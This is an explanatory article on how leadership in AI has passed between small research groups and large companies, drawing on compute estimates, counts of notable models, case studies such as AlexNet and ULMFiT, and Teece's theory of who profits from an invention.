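# How leadership in frontier AI passes between small research groups and large companies

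## What it means to lead in AI, and who leads now

Organisations of very different sizes do research in artificial intelligence, from university laboratories, non-profits and start-ups to a handful of companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computers. The lead has changed hands repeatedly since 2012. Small groups have reached results that richer organisations then developed and sold, and researchers have left big companies to start laboratories that caught up with their former employers. Following these changes requires a few technical terms and a clear definition of "lead".

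### Models, training and the frontier

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, a developer starts with random parameters and runs text through the program. At each point the program outputs a guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. After trillions of guesses, the program can answer questions or write software. Before releasing a model, developers usually add further rounds of training in which people or automatic graders reward good answers.

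Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. For language models a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to produce the guess and four more to work out the adjustment. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling both the model and the text quadruples the bill.

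The leading companies no longer publish most of these numbers, so outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a widely used database of models, estimates compute either by counting operations from a model's design and data or by working from the hardware and how the developer used it, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index. When Epoch can do neither, it infers compute from test scores by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows. This last method is somewhat suspect because it will overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model.

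A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Most frontier models have come from very large training runs, so people often judge how close a developer is to the frontier by the compute used in its largest run. This measure is imperfect because a better method can reach the same performance with less compute.

### Three kinds of lead

"Leading in AI" can mean leading in ideas, systems or products. A group leads in ideas when it is the first to work out methods that other developers go on to use. This lead usually begins with a first demonstration, the earliest public evidence that a method or capability works, even if nobody outside the laboratory can use the result. An organisation leads in systems when its model performs best at the time, and in products when its service is the one people actually use, even if it isn't the best available.

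In late 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a good claim to lead in AI, but in different ways. Google researchers had published the Transformer, the network design behind large language models, in 2017. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest system in the ranking that Artificial Analysis, a model-testing firm, gave on 17 November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI had the largest reported audience. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relayed a Bloomberg report on 3 December.

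Ideas keep their value for a long time, so even a nine-year-old paper can support a present lead. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) recorded which published innovations each of the ten largest publicly documented language models used as of June 2023. Google's innovations were the most common, even excluding those of its sister laboratory DeepMind. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often.

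Which company leads in products depends on whether one counts users or revenue. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, but OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT is weekly. A monthly count includes people who open the app too rarely to appear in most weekly counts, so ChatGPT's lead is probably wider than the two figures suggest. By revenue, Anthropic is ahead. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August.

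### Small teams and small organisations

Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, about as many as in a university research group. They did the work at Google, which paid their salaries and supplied the computers, so the paper doesn't show a small group beating a large company. A small team inside a rich company can fail and try again at little expense, and if an experiment works, the company already has the resources to scale it up.

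A large developer is an organisation that can pay for the largest training runs of its time. A small research group is a university team, non-profit, volunteer group or young company with far less money and computing power than the leading developers of its time. A 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, cited by Allen and Taufer (2026) in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, gives an idea of the gap. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the processors on which most training runs) at once, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Allen and Taufer write that academics under such limits have often produced "ideas that later scale". They give no examples, and their article argues for wider access to research funding, so the remark is best treated as a claim to check.

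Some organisations are hard to classify. DeepMind operated with considerable independence from its parent company, Alphabet, which is why Cottier and colleagues list it separately from Google's other laboratories. But Alphabet spent $1.5 billion on it in 2019, so by then DeepMind should count as a large developer despite its independence.

The phrase "of its time" also matters because organizations grow. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and Anthropic began in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees. Both are now large developers, so a result from either in 2026 is not evidence of what a poorly funded group can do. Results from their early years might be, depending on how poorly funded they really were.

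### Who has built the leading systems

Several labs have held the record for the world's largest training run. Cottier and colleagues reconstructed the sequence for 2012 to 2023 and found Google's laboratories ahead for much of the 2010s. DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, which played the board game Go, then set the record. OpenAI matched it soon after its founding and, with help from a partnership with Microsoft announced in 2019, later took the record with GPT-4 at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over thirty times the worked example above. OpenAI's largest run grew a million-fold in six years, or tenfold a year, while Google's grew about ten-million-fold in eleven years, or a little more than fourfold a year. Meta grew as fast as OpenAI but never took the lead; it came closest in May 2022, when its largest run was a sixth the size of the record. Anthropic, barely two years old, trained Claude 2 with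 an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far below the 7 × 10²⁴ of Google's PaLM 2. All of these figures are estimates, and they cover only models that companies made public.

So the position was open to young organisations that could raise the money. Universities could not, and they had largely dropped out of this contest by 2021. Companies built 11% of the biggest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In image recognition that year, industry's models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Parameter count is only a rough proxy for computing power, which also depends on the amount of training data, but test results also shifted towards industry. Across twenty standard tests, in fields from translation to robotics, companies working alone or with universities held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

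The most recent annual count is even more lopsided. Industry made 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other kinds of organisation, and one from academia alone. Allen and Taufer note that academia had none the year before.

Epoch AI's staff pick the "notable" models in this count by hand, on criteria such as an advance in the state of the art, historical significance or a high rate of citation. Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census of AI models. This selection favours models that attract attention, and big companies are good at attracting it, so industry's true share of all useful models could be lower. But only a very large bias would change the result for the top models, which are expensive and hard to overlook.

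"Industry" is also a wide category that includes both Google and start-ups in their first year. OpenAI made 19 of the notable models of 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. DeepSeek, a Chinese company much younger than Alibaba, made four, as did the research arm of the electronics firm LG. The 91.6% figure therefore compares companies with universities, but doesn't show how much of the work came from small companies.

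Three companies led frontier AI at the end of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), dated 18 November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. The ranking uses a composite score that gives equal weight to office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also topped Epoch AI's own index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Agreement between two separate measures on the top pair is reasonable evidence that the order is real.

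The current lead is also very recent, and a lead at this level can last only a few weeks. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that two older models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shared the top of Epoch's index. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5.5 58 points, GPT-6 Astra 57 and the best Google model 50. Google then released Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place with 60, but Fable 5.2 had overtaken it by mid-November. The leader also depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Artificial Analysis' tests of scientific research workflows and of robotics, while Gemini 4 Neon beat Fable 5.2 by one point on coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own.

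The same three companies keep overtaking one another, though, with others well behind. Anyone may download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so these models are the natural starting point for a group that cannot afford a large training run. In late October the best open-weight model scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' index, 12 points below the leading model, and its developer had not yet released the weights.

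### What the counts leave out

These figures all describe finished systems. If a university laboratory invents a method and Google builds a model with it, the model counts toward Google's total but not the university's. A small group could in principle supply half the ideas in the field and not appear in the AI Index.

It is less clear whether small groups supply many of the ideas. Cottier and colleagues tried to measure ideas directly with their adoption counts, which large companies also dominate. Google, OpenAI and Meta produced most of the innovations that the researchers identified in large language models, which counts against the view that small groups come up with the ideas and large companies only scale them up.

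However, the totals make credit look more certain than it is. Google is credited with LayerNorm, a technique that makes training more stable, but its three authors all worked at the University of Toronto, and only one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, also had a post at Google. The publication database behind the citation figures credited OpenAI with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Toronto researchers published in 2012, three years before OpenAI existed. One of those researchers had moved to OpenAI by the time a journal reprinted the paper. Cottier and colleagues noticed this entry and removed it by hand. Researchers keep their reputations when they change employers, and a table of companies tends to credit the place where they ended up.

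If large companies build nearly all the leading systems, the most obvious way small groups could still lead is in ideas. Totals by company are too coarse to establish whether they do. We have to look at particular cases and check who had the result first, how much money and computing power they had at the time, and whether anyone richer was already close.

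## How a small group can reach a result first

Image recognition in 2011 and 2012 is a useful first case because it is unusually well documented. Two university groups beat the best published methods on well-known tests, and both recorded which computers they used and how long training took. Several of the results also come from contests whose organisers kept the test images secret, so entrants could not tune their programs to the answers.

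### Image recognition on gaming hardware

The earlier of the two groups worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano that two Swiss universities run jointly. By 2012 the group's neural networks had won eight international pattern recognition contests, according to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013). The three wins in 2009 were all in handwriting recognition. Schmidhuber (2012) lists German traffic signs and Chinese handwriting among the 2011 wins, and contests in outlining and detecting objects in images followed in 2012.

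IDSIA's image programs were convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a high number where the image contains a particular local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A pooling step then keeps only the highest number in each small patch, which shrinks the image and makes the pattern's exact position matter less. After several rounds of filtering and pooling, the last layers convert the result into a score for each possible label. The filters start as random numbers, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each number contributed to an error and adjusts it.

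Kunihiko Fukushima had published a layered network of this kind in 1980, and by 1990 Yann LeCun and colleagues had used backpropagation to train convolutional networks on handwritten digits. But training a big network on an ordinary processor took weeks, months or even years. Graphics cards suited the work because they do many simple multiplications at once to draw video games, and a convolutional network consists mostly of simple multiplications.

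*Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues at IDSIA, cites earlier attempts to run convolutional networks on graphics cards, going back to 2006. Earlier programmers had either fixed the network's design to suit particular hardware or relied on general-purpose software libraries. The IDSIA code let the researchers freely change the number and size of the layers, and it trained large networks in days, so they could try many designs. They used a single computer with four gaming cards, two GTX 480s and two GTX 580s.

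In the final of the traffic-sign contest in August 2011, IDSIA's program mislabelled 0.56% of the signs. People averaged 1.16% and the next-best program 1.69%, according to a later account by Schmidhuber, one of the winners. An interview in KDnuggets' *How Deep Learning Keeps Winning Competitions* (2012) mentions that The New York Times also reported that the program had beaten rival software and a human expert.

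*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) then described a slightly better system. The group trained 25 networks, some on the original images and some on versions with altered contrast, and averaged their answers. The combined system misclassified 68 of 12,569 test signs (0.54%) after 37 hours of training on four GPUs. On Chinese characters, the same approach cut the best published error from 10.01% to 6.5%, and that training would have taken more than a year without GPUs. The group also showed that its networks did not need unsupervised pre-training, a preliminary round of learning from unlabelled data that other researchers had recently recommended.

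The traffic sign images were small, at 48 by 48 pixels after resizing, and came in only 43 types. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto, took on a much harder task. The ImageNet contest required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled examples for training. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among the program's five best guesses. Their network, AlexNet, won the 2012 contest with an error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers built on hand-designed image features, had 26.2%.

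AlexNet had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 cards. Its winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on a larger collection of about 15 million images. Training all seven therefore probably took over a month on two cards, or less time on more cards. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points.

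The Toronto group also drew heavily on earlier work. It inherited the convolutional design and took its simplified neuron, the ReLU, from a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton. A small test network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with traditional neurons. Hinton's group had introduced another component, dropout, only that year. Dropout switches off a random half of the neurons in a layer at each training step. Without it, the network overfitted badly, learning the training images too closely to do well on new ones. Krizhevsky and his co-authors noted that their two-card layout somewhat resembled IDSIA's columns of networks.

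Several parts were new, or at least unusual. The group split one network across two cards because it could not fit in a single card's three gigabytes of memory. This cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a one-card network with half as many filters. A step that damps a filter's output when neighbouring filters give high numbers cut the error by another 1.2 points. Neither explains much of the group's 10.9-point lead. Most of it probably came from training a large convolutional network on enough pictures, which earlier researchers had lacked the hardware or the data to do.

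IDSIA was the first to show that convolutional networks on GPUs could beat all other methods in a public image contest, and Toronto showed that this still held for large, varied photographs. Both were university laboratories working with consumer hardware, so whether small groups can lead in ideas doesn't depend on which one gets more of the credit. No company had published a comparable result on these tests, although one may have had unpublished work.

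Both groups depended on things that other people had paid for. ImageNet was probably the most expensive input to AlexNet, because its builders hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label millions of images. The Toronto group could simply use it. IDSIA had a European Union grant for research on robots, and both laboratories drew on decades of published work. The two groups added skilled programming and a willingness to bet on a method that had long been too slow.

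Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". A rich company could buy more GPUs and collect more data without waiting. Google bought the three researchers' company the following year.

### What a discovery costs

*AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, in Dive into Deep Learning, estimates that one AlexNet training run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Perhaps discovery took so little compute only because GPUs were new to the field and easy gains remained. To see whether anything similar holds for language models, we need to know how much compute it took to discover more recent ideas.

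*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power it took to develop 36 innovations that contributed to Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether legal limits on computing power would slow research into better methods. He included only methods for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only those that the developers had used or cited as inspiration.

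For each innovation, Barnett made two estimates from the original paper. The first is the total number of operations in the paper's experiments, which he calculated by adding up the compute for every model trained. The second is the hardware capacity, or how many trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s) the researchers' chips could do together. For the Transformer, he counted all the models in the 2017 paper, including the versions with parts removed for comparison, and estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. That is about sixty times the compute used to train AlexNet, and still well within reach of a university.

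The two estimates can be very far apart, as a selection from Barnett's list shows.

| Innovation | Year | Origin | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 2015 | University | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Company | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW (a rule for adjusting parameters) | 2017 | University | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
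| ZeRO (spreads a model's memory over many chips) | 2019 | Company | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute part of the Transformer) | 2022 | University | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (how to balance model size and data) | 2022 | Company | 1.05 × 10²³ | No figure |
| Context parallelism (splits long texts over many chips) | 2023 | University | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400,000 |
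| Multi-head latent attention (saves memory) | 2024 | Company | 1.6 × 10²³ | No figure |

Nine of the 36 needed very few operations. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so the researchers could check the answers without training a whole model. Some still needed a large cluster for a short time, because a method for coordinating thousands of chips is hard to test on eight chips.

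Barnett found that about half of the innovations needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that about half needed no more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU, could provide. He concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow the invention of new methods much.

A small research group, however, has to stay within limits on both total operations and hardware speed. A university with eight H100s could not have developed ZeRO, which used few operations but needed 50,000 TFLOP/s. In Barnett's appendix, 13 of the 36 innovations fall within both limits, taking 2 × 10²¹ FLOP as a round figure for GPT-2 and 8,000 TFLOP/s for the eight chips. SentencePiece, a program for splitting text, has no hardware figure but would very likely qualify too. So a group with one such machine could have developed a little over a third of these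 methods, including the Transformer, AdamW and FlashAttention.

Universities competed seriously with companies mainly on ideas that were cheap to test. Of the 36 innovations in the appendix, seven came from universities and 29 from companies. Universities produced five of the 13 that were cheap to test, but only two of the other 23. One of those two, context parallelism, ran on hardware that few universities could use.

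It's harder to say how many of the 29 innovations came from small groups in general, because Barnett's "industry" label covers young companies as well as Google. Five came from DeepSeek. Counting DeepSeek as a small group would raise the small groups' total to 12, and the list may include other small firms. But all five DeepSeek innovations used more compute than the GPT-2 limit, four of them over forty times more. DeepSeek is a young company with a lot of computers, so its innovations are weak evidence of what a poor group can do.

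Innovations are also taking more computation to develop. Among those that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), or tenfold in about two and a half years. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing performance per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must have been spending more money, perhaps nearly twice as much each year. If the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s.

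All eight innovations from 2024 used more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but there are two reasons to doubt that discoveries needing little compute have run out. First, at least six of the eight came from DeepSeek or Meta themselves, and a company can adopt its own new method long before it has heard of, tested and trusted one from outside. Low-compute ideas that universities published in 2024 may have come too late to be used in these models. Second, researchers with more hardware tend to run larger experiments, as Barnett's data show, whether or not the idea requires them.

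Barnett acknowledges that his figures cover only published experiments, and successful papers rarely report every dead end. If a team tried nine failed variants for each one that worked, all at the same scale, it would have used ten times the recorded compute. The recorded amount isn't necessarily the minimum needed, though, because a team with less compute might have found a more efficient way to reach the same result.

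He also leaves out the later work of checking that a method still helps in a much larger model. This matters because some methods show their full value only at large scale, and a small group cannot do the checking. The figures therefore cover only a first demonstration, which may be a small part of the cost of getting a method to the point where a developer would trust it in an expensive training run.

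Other gaps are harder to judge. Barnett couldn't include what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use in their closed models, and he left out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason. Developers are also more likely to cite their own work, which inflates the companies' share of the 36. The list is a fairly small sample of ideas that two companies adopted and wrote about.

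### Small teams and disruptive papers

Money aside, small groups might also do a different kind of work from large ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) make a well-known statistical argument for this in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to separate work that opens a new direction from work that extends an existing one, which a simple citation count cannot do.

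Their measure, the disruption index, relies on what later authors cite alongside a paper. If a paper replaces the work before it, later authors should cite it and stop citing its predecessors. If it builds on that work, they should cite both. The formula is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and nₖ the number that cite the references but not the paper. D runs from −1 (every later work cites the paper together with its sources) to 1 (later works cite only the paper).

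Suppose 60 later works cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references. Then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4, and the paper is fairly disruptive. Now suppose one of the references is a famous textbook, so 320 works, instead of 20, cite only the references. D falls to 40 / 400 = 0.1, even though the same number of works cite the paper.

Wu and his co-authors found that D, the measure of disruption, falls steadily as teams grow. A paper by one person was as likely as a paper by five to be among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Teams of ten produced more highly cited papers, and these tended to develop ideas that were already popular. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to gain recognition.

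Small and large teams may differ in their members and their subjects, so Wu and his co-authors compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and adjusted for topic. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. This is good evidence that team size contributes to the effect, although authors presumably choose larger teams for projects that need them, and adjusting for topic can't fully account for that.

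Applying the result to AI is also risky because the pattern has not been shown to hold there. It held in 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions were fields such as computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database covered only journal papers, so it omits the original versions of AlexNet, IDSIA's 2011 paper and the Transformer, which all appeared at conferences.

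Wu and his co-authors also measured the size of teams, not how much money they had. By that measure, Google's Transformer paper came from a fairly small team, while a project with fifty university authors comes from a large one, even if it has little money.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued in 2024 that citation inflation and changes in citing habits distort the index. When authors write longer reference lists, they are more likely to cite a paper's predecessors alongside it, which lowers D even if the paper is no less original. Missing data can raise D instead. If a database records no references for a work, then nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, and the work scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In Wu and his co-authors' software data, 69% of projects scored exactly 1, which makes it hard to tell the truly disruptive ones from the rest.

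### Academic and industrial AI research

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the gap in the journal data by studying AI conferences. It sorts papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether their authors worked in universities, companies or both. Papers from companies scored 42% higher on average on the disruption index than papers from universities. Among papers published in 2015, purely industrial ones were also 74% more likely than purely academic ones to be highly cited.

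The 42% difference may be smaller than it sounds. D can be positive, negative or zero, and when averages are close to zero, a small difference looks large as a percentage. An increase from 0.010 to 0.0142 would be 42%, but too small to notice in a single paper. The direction of the difference is still informative. Liang and colleagues suggest that companies often publish new network designs that make older ones obsolete, so later authors cite the new design and stop citing its predecessors.

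Universities did better than companies on novelty. Liang and his co-authors gave higher novelty scores to papers that cited combinations of journals and conferences rarely cited together elsewhere. In 2020 the median score of academic papers was 2.8 times that of industrial ones, and academic papers still scored higher after adjustments for subfield, team size and the authors' seniority. One of the highly novel papers applied a statistical method for handling uncertain labels to chest X-rays. Such work can be valuable, but a developer of general AI models has little reason to adopt it.

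Universities and companies differ most in the systems they build. In a set of 173 notable language and vision models, most of the leading ones around 2012 still came from universities, but in 2022 companies made 25 and universities made two. Stanford HAI's larger counts of notable models are consistent with this, though neither dataset can show who had the ideas.

A more recent study, *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026), casts some doubt on the size of the novelty gap. It covers 17,783 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and 25,305 American patents, all from 2000 to 2022, and measures novelty without using citations. A program picked out the methods, tools, datasets and metrics mentioned in each document, and a language model converted each term into a list of numbers, so that terms with similar meanings got similar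 numbers. A document counted as novel if it combined many terms whose numbers were far apart.

On this measure, academic and industrial papers had almost the same average novelty, 0.101 against 0.099, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for team size and other factors. University papers had 23% higher odds than industrial papers of being in the most novel tenth, so if 10 in 100 industrial papers were in that tenth, about 12 in 100 university papers would be. That difference was not significant at the usual 5% level either. For patents, the universities' odds were 45% higher and the evidence was stronger, but only 470 of the patents came purely from universities. Companies made the more unusual combinations involving datasets, perhaps because they own more data.

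The two novelty studies may disagree because they cover different ranges of subjects. Liang and his co-authors covered all of AI, where academics often apply a method to medicine or another distant field and cite that field's journals. Zhao and colleagues covered three conferences on language, where researchers work on similar problems and most of that variety disappears. If this is right, part of academia's large advantage in novelty comes from the range of subjects that universities study. Neither team asked experts whether the papers that scored as novel were in fact novel, a gap that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

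The results on disruption conflict more seriously. According to Wu and his co-authors, small teams should be disruptive, yet in AI, companies are more disruptive than universities. Team size can't explain all of this, because a company can put three people on a paper as easily as a university can. More likely, disruption in AI often requires a working system. Other researchers abandon an old method when they see a new one beat it on the standard tests, as happened after AlexNet, and since about 2012 it has taken more and more computing power to beat the old method convincingly. A university may therefore have the more unusual idea but lack the computing power to persuade others to adopt it.

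Barnett's list is the most relevant of these measures because it starts from methods that leading developers adopted and traces who invented them and what resources that took. It supports the limited claim that small groups can reach an important result first when testing it takes few resources. They have done so several times in language models, but companies have found more of the methods that came into use.

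None of these datasets records how much money a team had. The closest evidence is a comparison by Wu and his co-authors of papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies. Among those papers, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that cautious reviewers may choose safe projects, or that teams find it hard to change course after promising a particular result in a proposal. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is some evidence that small teams can lose their advantage when funding comes with conditions.

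## How funding decides whether a first result becomes a product

A few graphics cards can be enough for a first demonstration, but a product also needs computing power to serve all its users, a way to reach them, and money to keep operating until they pay. The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that whoever owns the other resources needed to sell an invention often earns the profit from it, even if someone else invented it.

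### Who profits from an invention

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of Teece's 1986 paper, starts with how easily others can copy an invention. Coca-Cola can sell its drink while keeping the formula secret, so it has little to fear from imitators. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, is at the other extreme because anyone can use it after reading a description. Patents help less than people expect, because competitors can often design around them at modest cost.

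The other factor is who owns the complementary assets, the things an inventor needs besides the invention to profit from it. Some are generic. The inventor of a new running shoe, for example, can hire a factory, because ordinary equipment can make most of the shoe. Others are specialised, like the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. If an invention is easy to copy and a few firms control the specialised assets, Teece expects those firms to take most of the profit.

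His main example is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company that also sold records and films, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The machine was complicated, and EMI wasn't equipped to provide the extensive training and servicing that hospitals needed. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's main features once it was on the market. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

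Complementary assets, such as factories and distribution, matter less at the start, when firms are still trying out very different designs. They become decisive once one design dominates and firms compete on price and volume. A follower who copies an idea early and improves it can therefore end up setting the standard.

The IBM PC of 1981 was the reverse of the scanner. Its technology was ordinary, but IBM's name attracted software writers and got the machine into shops. Teece thought IBM might have eclipsed Apple for good. But much of the profit from personal computers later went to two of IBM's suppliers, Microsoft and Intel, and IBM sold its PC business in 2005. The theory can explain this, because the operating system and the processor turned out to be the assets that nobody could easily replace, but such assets are much easier to identify afterwards than in advance.

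A published AI method is easy to copy because the paper explains how it works and the code is often free to download. Patents have made little difference. Google patented the Transformer, and its competitors use the design anyway.

Computing power is a generic asset, since the same chips can train any model and several companies rent them out. A small group could in principle rent enough of them, but the largest training runs now cost more than any university can pay. Customers are harder to get than computing power, while Google can add a model to a search engine that billions of people already use. Teece's theory therefore predicts that a small group that publishes an AI method will get the credit but little of the money, unless it finds a backer or becomes a company itself.

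### ULMFiT and pretrained language models

In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a method called ULMFiT and gave away the code. As Howard and Ruder (2018) explain in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, programs that sorted texts, for example into good and bad film reviews, usually learned from scratch and needed many labelled examples. Image researchers had a quicker way. They took a network that had already learned from ImageNet and trained it a little further on their own pictures, a step known as fine-tuning. ULMFiT did something similar for text:

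1. Howard and Ruder pretrained a network to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words in all.
2. They continued the same training on text from the task itself, such as film reviews. This needed no labels.
3. They added two new layers that turn the network's output into a label, and trained the result on labelled examples.

The network was an LSTM, an older design than the Transformer. It reads one word at a time and carries a running memory forward.

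The difficulty was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites what it learned earlier. Howard and Ruder reduced this by adjusting the lower layers, which hold more general knowledge, more gently than the upper ones. Their rule was

η(l − 1) = η(l) / 2.6

where η(l) is the learning rate of layer l, which sets how far each training step moves that layer's parameters. If the top layer has a rate of 0.01, the next one down has about 0.0038 and the one below that 0.0015. Howard and Ruder also raised the rates quickly over the first tenth of training and then lowered them slowly. In the last step they began by training only the top layer, and added one more layer with each pass through the data.

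On film reviews from IMDb, ULMFiT had an error rate of 4.6%, against 5.9% for the best earlier method. It had the lowest error on all six datasets, although the improvement on one was not statistically significant. Howard and Ruder write that they cut errors by 18–24% on the majority of the datasets, but by their own figures they did so on three of the six, and on two of the others the cut was under 5%.

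ULMFiT's results with few labels were more impressive. With 100 labelled reviews, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second step, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000. Pretraining helped most when the dataset was small. It cut the error from 10.67% to 5.69% on a set of 5,500 questions, but only from 5.52% to 5.38% on 120,000 news items. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reran the published code and got somewhat worse results on IMDb, but still treated ULMFiT as the strongest baseline for that dataset.

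Neither author had much money for this work. Howard and his wife, Rachel Thomas, ran fast.ai, which offered free courses and software. In the Latent Space interview *The End of Finetuning*, he recalls that the group never had more than two people and that his first attempt beat the best academic result on IMDb within hours. Ruder, a doctoral student in Ireland supported by two public funders, offered to write the paper because he could use it for his PhD.

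The researchers gave no budget, but the rule of thumb for training compute gives a rough scale. Their network had roughly 24 million parameters, so one pass through the Wikipedia text took about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Even fifty passes would have needed less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, about as much as training AlexNet.

Andrew Dai and Quoc Le built a fine-tuned language model at Google in 2015, before ULMFiT, and Howard admits that he hadn't known about it. But to do well, their model had to be pretrained on millions of documents of the same kind as those in the task. Howard and Ruder put its error on IMDb at 7.64%. ULMFiT was the first to show that a single model, pretrained once on general text, could do well on many classification tasks after fine-tuning on very few labels.

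OpenAI took the next step in June 2018 with the model now known as GPT-1. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, names Dai and Le's paper and ULMFiT as the closest earlier work. GPT-1 kept the pretraining and fine-tuning but replaced the LSTM with a Transformer, which can make use of longer stretches of text, and was trained on more than 7,000 books. It beat the best earlier results on nine of 12 datasets. Many of these covered tasks that ULMFiT had not been tested on, such as answering exam questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

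OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the work extends ULMFiT. According to Howard, Alec Radford told a reporter that he had doubted whether pretraining on general text would work until he read the ULMFiT paper. Howard is not neutral, but OpenAI's acknowledgement makes his account believable.

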